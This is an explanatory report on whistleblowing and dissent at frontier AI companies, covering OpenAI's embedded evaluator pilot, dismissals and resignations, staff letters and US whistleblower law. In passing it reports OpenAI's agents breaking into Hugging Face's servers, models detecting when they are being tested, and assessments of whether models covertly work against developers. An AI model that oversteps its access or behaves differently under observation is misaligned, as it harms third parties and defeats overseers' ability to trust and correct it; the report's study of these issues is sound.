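The researchers had feared that METR would lose access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

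So OpenAI did not drop METR, and the new assessments go well beyond the six days it allowed in the summer. But the assessors still see less than employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

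Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees whom the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who isn't on the list and thinks Apollo is looking in the wrong place therefore can't say so without the company finding out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

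Some of this is defensible, since employees can be wrong and asking the company to confirm a claim can catch mistakes. Apollo may also tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which should make a refusal embarrassing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concluded that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

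*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. But it makes less sense for a finding such as "the company overstated how well its monitoring works", because the public can't use that to attack anyone.

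These arrangements partly meet the letter's request for clear rules. Employees on the approved list now have much less reason to fear that talking to an assessor is misconduct, while everyone else has a clearer warning not to talk to one.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI did not adequately protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and technical secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. *OpenAI #8*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, relays his claim that HR then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He also says that OpenAI questioned him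 about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty to the company before firing him.

OpenAI gave a leak as its main reason for firing Aschenbrenner. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document on AI safety with outside researchers, and the company said it contained confidential information. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him for the leak instead of just warning him. If his account is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence, because employers rarely admit that they fired someone partly for raising concerns. However, the public has only his word for the conversation. Former colleagues have repeated the accusation, but they may have learned of it from him.

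The second case has less evidence on either side. Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders can't assess an accusation of discrimination without hearing from the colleague or seeing the complaint, and a company has good reason to keep both private.

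*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed this. That is probably true, but outsiders would find it equally hard to prove that it wasn't.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Timing alone is weak evidence that a company dismissed employees for raising safety concerns. For example, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing. If the company dismisses 1% of its staff for misconduct every year (an invented figure), about four of the signers would lose their jobs within a year even if nobody held the petition against them. Each could truthfully say that the company fired them months after they spoke up. The dismissal of three safety researchers in one week is much harder to attribute to chance.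 All three had also posted on X in September about pacing or safety, according to CNBC. But a single leak investigation could produce the same cluster, particularly if it began with the people who talk most to outsiders.

An employee who really broke a rule may still have been dismissed for raising safety concerns. Suppose that 100 researchers regularly talk to outside experts, and 60 of them have shared something they shouldn't have. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic then has a 60% chance of finding a genuine violation. The company can document it accurately, even though the critic would have kept their job if they hadn't spoken up. Judging whether the dismissal was retaliation therefore requires knowing how the company treated the other 59 who broke the rules.

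That comparison is the best test, but only the employer has the records for it. An employee who sues can demand them, along with managers' messages and the date the investigation began. An investigation that started before the employee complained is much less suspicious than one that started the week after. Some laws also make the employer prove part of its case. An employee who settles early usually never sees this material, and neither does the public.

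Korbak could also lose a legal case even if he proved that OpenAI fired him for talking to METR. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, wrote after the October firings that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that he had no firm view of the firings because the facts were unknown. Korbak has a better argument than most leakers that he had permission, because OpenAI itself had invited METR in and made him its contact, but permission is a separate question from whistleblower protection.

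The distinction between internal and external disclosure also matters in Aschenbrenner's case. He took his security memo to the board and sent his brainstorming document to outsiders. OpenAI said it fired him over the brainstorming document. An employer that wants to punish someone for an internal report is much safer if it can cite an external disclosure instead.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which was in force when the company fired the three researchers in October, promises to protect people from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. But a company that sincerely believes it fired someone for leaking will also believe it has kept this promise.

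### The case for protecting secrets

OpenAI would have reason to control information even if it cared only about safety. Aschenbrenner complained that it guarded its secrets too loosely. A document describing how a new model works could help a rival company or a foreign government build the same thing, and neither would necessarily copy the safeguards. Outside evaluators make information harder to control because the same few organisations assess several competitors, so no company could let every researcher decide alone what to tell them. METR, for instance, published an assessment of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research within days of signing up for OpenAI's pilot.

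The three fired researchers accept some of this, since they complained that the leak to The Information had damaged their work. Balesni's negotiations required several competing companies to trust each other, and they would have less reason to if confidential details appeared in the news.

This interest justifies clear rules and dismissal for serious or repeated breaches, but it is a much weaker justification for firing people without telling them what they did. OpenAI may have withheld details from the public to protect other employees' privacy or to prepare for a lawsuit. But if Korbak's account is right, it also refused to tell him. Giving him a list of the messages it objected to would have revealed no secrets, because he already knew everything he had shared.

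### Six named whistleblowers

Dismissal is only one possible outcome for an insider who speaks up. AIWI published six cases about people who gave their names, along with anonymous cases from the same pool of more than 70. It invited the six people to comment, but not all replied.

| Whistleblower | Employer | Concern | What AIWI reports about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Safety, and limits on what former staff could say | Resigned and refused to sign the exit agreement |
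| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on AI's risks | Pushed out after executives blocked a paper |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from the company's products | Disclosed internal documents and testified |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual output from an image generator | Went to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate |
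| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Workplace and vehicle safety | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but can't find work |

Only Kokotajlo worked at a company whose main business is building frontier models. Gebru led research on AI ethics at Google, but her case dates from 2020, before the current race to build more capable models. Poulson, Haugen and Krupski raised concerns about a search engine, a social network and a carmaker. The study is therefore better evidence about large technology companies than about AI labs.

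Three of the six later founded AI accountability organisations. One, who by elimination must be Jones, still works for the company they complained about. At least half had legal support. Krupski's experience is the most discouraging, because he did what lawyers advise and won in court, but ended up with less money than many AI engineers earn in a month.

Whether an employee was dismissed can be disputed. AIWI counts Gebru's departure as a dismissal, whereas Google said it had accepted her resignation.

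Like Beri and Baker's sample, this one leaves out people whose complaints never became public, so an employee can infer very little about their own prospects from the fact that half the group founded organisations. It is more informative that only one person stayed in the job, even among these successful cases.

### Whether dismissals silence other staff

Korbak and his colleagues wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They have friends inside the company and so are in a position to know, but they also have an interest in saying so, and they gave no examples. Wang's public warning that anyone who raises concerns "could be next" may itself have frightened people.

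Their account is also hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024. He said there was already a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. Korbak and his colleagues describe a company where people could disagree openly until the week of the firings. The culture may have improved after 2024, or it may have differed between teams. People may also remember a workplace more fondly just after losing it.

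The firings evidently didn't silence everyone. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen sources told Axios about their fears over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But those sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many worked at OpenAI or how many more would have talked if not for the firings. Fear might also lead employees who still speak up to give reporters the concerns they used to post on Slack under their own names, which would leave OpenAI with less internal criticism and more leaks.

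The most convincing proof would be a comparison over time. OpenAI could count the safety concerns that staff raised under their own names in the six months before and after October 2026, and an independent body could ask staff at several companies whether they feel safe raising concerns. Suppose the share who feel safe fell from 80% to 55% at OpenAI but only from 80% to 75% at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where nothing similar had happened. About 20 points of the fall would then be specific to OpenAI, and the firings would be the most likely explanation. A fall in reports alone would prove much less, because staff could be reporting less out of fear or because they had fewer concerns.

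Interviews could show what harm the silence did if researchers found employees who had seen a specific problem, intended to report it and changed their minds because of the firings. Even a few documented cases would be stronger evidence than any number of former colleagues saying that people are afraid. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI would be well placed to look for such cases if they could read Slack and talk to anyone.

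## Public resignations and staff letters

Employees who resign before speaking out cannot be fired for it. Three weeks before news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and posted what is probably the most widely read warning to come from inside an AI company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o, and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

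According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

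Many reports said that Coxon gave up his equity. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months and that he had left after four. So he gave up shares he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked shares he already owned. It was still an expensive time to leave, because his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut on the 19th. Nobody has published what those shares would have been worth. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which makes his criticism of that company more credible, since he could lose money if people act on it.

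Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by the afternoon of 10 September it had over 150 million views. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was smaller. The view count was about 25 times that of Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI.

Current colleagues backed Coxon within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon, whose account Benton called "broadly accurate".

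Hubinger agreed with Coxon's warning more than with the accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, and believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". But a statement that the company has no plan means more coming from the person in charge of the work than from a pretraining researcher who had been there four months. The writer Cal Newport, a critic of such warnings, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he pointed out that former lab employees had made similar claims since 2023.

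### Whether he disclosed anything new

Coxon disclosed no new facts about any specific decision, test or incident. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon proposed no legislation and offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

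Coxon's own interview with Axios supports the critics on this point. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Anyone outside the company could make that prediction from its incentives. His most concrete observation was that models detect when people are testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them, but developers had already published similar findings.

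Coxon still counts as a whistleblower in the broad sense, which includes warnings of danger, but not in the narrower sense Krietzberg seems to have had in mind. The difference matters because an investigator can demand the records of a particular test but can do very little with a general charge of recklessness.

Coxon may have had a good reason to be vague, since a former employee can usually avoid the risk of a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality by giving opinions without examples. Forlini, despite her criticism, thought his lack of detail might encourage colleagues who don't want to carry the burden of proof. It is also possible that he had no examples to give.

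### The response in Congress and New York

On 9 September, the day after the post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction than earlier statements by AI company staff had drawn, with comments from lawmakers who rarely join these debates.

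By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that they had only "concepts of a plan". Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centres.

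Some lawmakers thought Coxon had overstated the danger. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat supported a select committee, partly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to spend time learning about AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore AI but that "we need AI to flourish," and asked for prudent policymaking.

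The most serious legislative effort was a bill that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms under discussion, citing Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

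These talks were under way before Coxon's post. In July, Thune had already described the bill to Reuters as a long-running project. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on the bill before the August recess but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. The post may have given the senators a reason to hurry.

Other bills followed. On 24 September four senators, two from each party, announced a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the same month.

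The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would also testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The witness list included representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. One of the bills before the council would let whistleblowers share in the fines the city recovers from AI companies. Others would let injured people sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation of some systems before deployment in the city.

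Congress had enacted none of this by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major federal proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December. The resignation led to no new federal duty or penalty for the companies. Coxon's warning stays at level 1 because statements are the only results anyone can confidently trace to it.

### The summer's incidents and the election

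Even the statements had other causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic announced a similar but less severe incident of its own. METR published its investigation of the OpenAI case on 26 August, less than two weeks before Coxon's post. OpenAI's research chief, Jakub Pachocki, also published his concerns about AI in the week Coxon resigned, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, citing the danger that AI could speed up its own development. Congress would probably have heard a lot about AI that week even if Coxon had not resigned.

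Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more weight on anger about data centres. Polls showed public opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one nearby, and 77% in a third were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more ready to believe it was endangering them. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. The trigger can be nearly arbitrary, such as which large accounts share a post first. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

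Two earlier warnings from 2026 help separate these explanations. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February, before the incidents, and his letter drew about 1 million views in two days. In July, when the Hugging Face incident was already in the news, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Yet lawmakers responded more widely to the September post by Coxon, a junior researcher, than to either warning. So the incidents and the anger about data centres weren't enough by themselves, and Coxon's post probably added something, though it is hard to say how much because METR's findings had come out since July and the election was closer.

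The election made it easy for members of Congress to call for action on AI but hard for them to act. A member could demand urgent action in September knowing that the House was about to leave for six weeks, and many Democrats already described AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won. They won both houses and now have a chance to pass a bill, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If they succeed, Coxon will deserve some credit for making the subject prominent, but the incidents and the voters will also have contributed.

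### Anthropic's slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Some reporters connected the two events. The New York Times noted that the essay came just days after an employee had quit over safety (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026).

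Amodei wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the Hugging Face incident, both of which date from the summer. He took his central phrase, "pacing the frontier", from the July letter, so there is better evidence for the letter's influence on him than for Coxon's. Anthropic had also said before the essay that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On the same day as the essay, Altman promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI, which suggests a cause common to both companies. Coxon can't be ruled out as part of that cause, because he had accused both. The news could also have led Amodei to publish that Saturday, even if the essay had been ready for weeks.

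The more substantial change came on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

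No public evidence links the delay to Coxon. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay came 12 weeks after the resignation, whereas OpenAI had dropped its exit terms six days after Vox exposed them. The delay does fit Coxon's complaint about racing, and he was still putting pressure on Anthropic, speaking to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the stock market debut. But he was at most one of many critics. Several other safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic, and days before the debut a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that it was not a safe lab.

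The delay also seems to have hurt Anthropic less than a safety advocate might expect, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have valued the company more for being careful, or they may have been reacting to something else. The delay will count as changed conduct (level 3) if outsiders can confirm that training started late. At present they have only Amodei's word, though evaluators with employee-like access could check.

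### Leike and other earlier resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was much more senior and gave more specific reasons for leaving. On 17 May 2024, the day Vox published its first story on the exit agreements, he followed his two-word announcement with a longer explanation. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

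Leike's complaint about computing power was a factual claim that reporters could check, and Fortune's sources confirmed it within days. Leike therefore disclosed more than Coxon did, though Lichtenberg calls their posts nearly identical.

| Resignation | What the person claimed | Views on X | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety, and the safety team lacked computing power | 6.1 million | Public replies from Altman and Brockman; a new board safety committee 11 days later |
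| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from several connected crises | About 1 million in two days | No known change at Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million in two days | Dozens of members of Congress called for action; no federal law by 4 December |

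The committee that OpenAI's board set up on 28 May 2024 could raise Leike's case from level 1 to level 2. But OpenAI was also in the middle of the scandal over exit agreements at the time, and Altman initially sat on the committee. The committee came too late to help Leike's team, which OpenAI had already disbanded.

Sharma's letter was the vaguest of the three, and it is hard to see what Anthropic could have changed in response. Gizmodo noted that he blamed a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis", and cited a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism in support.

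Neither the speaker's seniority nor the level of detail explains how much attention these warnings received. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, but Congress reacted far less to him than to Coxon. Employees considering a public resignation therefore can't predict much about its effect from the quality of their evidence.

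The effect of a resignation also depends on what the person does next. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 and continued similar research there, so OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a rival. Coxon left the industry, which helped no competitor. In both cases the company lost an internal critic, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and can still argue with its leaders about the next model.

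### The letter that brought Altman back

Individual resignations rarely threaten a company, but a mass resignation could destroy one. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff used this power against the board that was supposed to oversee the company, threatening to quit unless it reinstated Sam Altman as CEO and resigned.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of it came from screenshots that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied. Senior insiders had taken their concerns to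 the board and the board had acted on them, which is what a whistleblowing policy is meant to make possible.

By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in support of him. The signatories threatened to join the two men at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees, if the board refused. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman was back in charge within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

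This response is level 3 on the scale, and no safety complaint by AI staff has produced one as quick or as complete. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could leave together without a gap in their pay. The company couldn't have replaced nine-tenths of its staff, and their departure would have left the directors with very little to oversee.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. A hypothetical employee with $2 million in shares could have lost all of it if the company collapsed, and signing the letter might have prevented that. If the same employee signed a letter demanding a six-month delay for safety tests, and the delay cut the value of the shares by 10%, the employee would lose $200,000. Employees may be equally sincere in both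 cases, but they have a financial incentive to sign the first letter and not the second.

The board made things worse by explaining almost nothing. Staff hadn't seen Sutskever's memo, so they had to choose between a leader most of them liked and directors whose reasons they didn't know. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft and that colleagues had pressed them to sign. So not all 700 people who signed had considered the board's case and rejected it.

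The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. On that account, the episode was not simply a vote against safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the breakdown of trust can't be fully separated from safety, because a board needs information it can trust to oversee safety.

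Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the letter weakened the board's strongest power, which was to remove the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could still legally do so, but they now knew that the staff might walk out if they tried. Future directors would need evidence they could show employees, but much of what insiders tell a board is confidential.

### The former employees' court brief

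In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief opposing the company's plan to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer control the business. They filed it in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor. They argued that nonprofit control, which the 2023 letter had weakened, was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that removing it would break promises the company had made to recruit people.

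Unlike Musk's lawyers, the twelve former employees had worked at OpenAI and could describe what its leaders told staff about the nonprofit, including how the company used its unusual structure to attract researchers who cared about safety. In the same filing, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. Several of the twelve, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, had also signed the right to warn letter. The brief came within a year of May 2024, when OpenAI released former staff from its ban on criticism. Before the release, some of the twelve would have risked their equity by joining such a brief.

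On 5 May 2025, less than four weeks after the filing, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors and received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments on safety and governance in return for not opposing the plan.

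Those commitments come close to level 4, but the former employees don't deserve most of the credit. OpenAI said it had changed course after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, who could have blocked the plan. Musk's lawsuit was already under way, and nonprofits and academics had been campaigning for months. The brief was useful because it supplied evidence to people who had power over OpenAI, but it did not itself force the company to change.

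### Letters on pacing and military use

The July 2026 letter on pacing had more signatories than any of these, including some who ran the companies. The signatories asked the government to act, so employees could sign without defying their managers. The letter is therefore weak evidence of staff power, even though Amodei adopted its language two months later. Letters about military work are a harder test of that power because employees are asking their employer to turn down a customer.

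In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to hold to the same limits. The signers feared that the government would play the companies off against each other.

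On 27 February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and that night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Altman said it contained similar protections, but critics inside and outside the company doubted this. Within days he conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also announced clearer wording against domestic surveillance, which is a level 2 change. Staff objections probably contributed, but so did angry customers, many of whom were switching to Anthropic's Claude. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March.

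In April hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but within days the company had reportedly signed a deal for it. Google had given way to a similar protest in 2018, when more than 3,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let that contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

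The Maven contract was small, and about a dozen people had resigned over it. In 2026 Google was competing for much larger military contracts. Its rivals had already accepted the work, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. The staff who wrote to Pichai had not collectively threatened to leave.

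## What existing law protects

An employee who doesn't have the support of hundreds of colleagues has to rely on the law. In the United States, protection depends on what the employee reports, who receives the report and where the employee works. No federal law specifically covers warnings about AI, so a worried researcher usually has to show that the concern falls under a law written for some other kind of wrongdoing.

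### Federal law on fraud and other specific wrongs

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists reinstatement and back pay with interest among the remedies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward scheme and gave people who report to the agency a separate right to sue. Neither act protects a researcher who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon, unless the company has also misled investors.

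SEC Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI, forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing reports to the agency, even by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, describes the SEC as having lost interest in enforcing the rule. The SEC also paid whistleblowers $60 million in its 2025 fiscal year, far less than in earlier years.

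The Justice Department has run its own whistleblower reward program since 2024. It pays only for information the department doesn't already have. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can usually expect to avoid prosecution. Employee and company therefore each have a reason to report first, and the law firm Debevoise warns employers that staff may skip the internal hotline.

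Two other federal laws apply in narrower situations. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees below management level who act together over pay or working conditions, even when they talk to reporters. It might cover a joint complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements but is unlikely to cover a warning that a model endangers the public. A law on defence contractors protects employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, noted that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI became Pentagon partners in July 2025. The contractor law comes closest of any federal law to protecting a warning about a danger that breaks no law, although a company could argue that it covers only dangers connected with the company's military work.

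### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic's employees gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company registered shares for its November 2026 stock market debut. Staff at Meta, Microsoft and Google already had it.

A listed company must also regularly describe its business and risks to investors, which gives employees more official statements to compare with what they see at work. Suppose a company says in its prospectus that it runs a certain test on every model before release, and a researcher knows it skipped the test last month. The researcher could report suspected shareholder fraud if the skipped test would matter to investors. A colleague who thinks the test is too weak has no such claim, because the company described the test accurately.

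Private companies can also defraud investors, and their employees are already protected if they report it to the SEC. A stock market listing mainly extends that protection to employees who tell their boss instead. A company can narrow what employees can report as fraud by disclosing its risks. If its prospectus warns that its models might cause a catastrophe, an employee who repeats the warning isn't exposing a fraud.

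### California's general whistleblower law

For most people at frontier developers, the main protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of any federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. An employee who misunderstood the law can still win. Young (2026), in *What Happens with False Whistleblower Claims?*, cites a recent appeals court decision to that effect in a case brought by a forklift operator at a produce company.

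California's rules on proof are unusually favourable to employees. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). If the employer succeeds, the employee doesn't count as the winning party and can't recover legal fees (Borkenheim, *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*).

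Section 1102.5 has two large gaps for AI. It covers only employees, but frontier developers often use contractors for work such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It also requires a suspected violation of law, the gap that the signatories of the 2024 letter complained about.

California courts also allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin argues that such suits give AI staff significant rights without the hurdles in the state's newer AI law, though the employee must still persuade a court that an established policy was at stake.

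### Which companies SB 53 reaches

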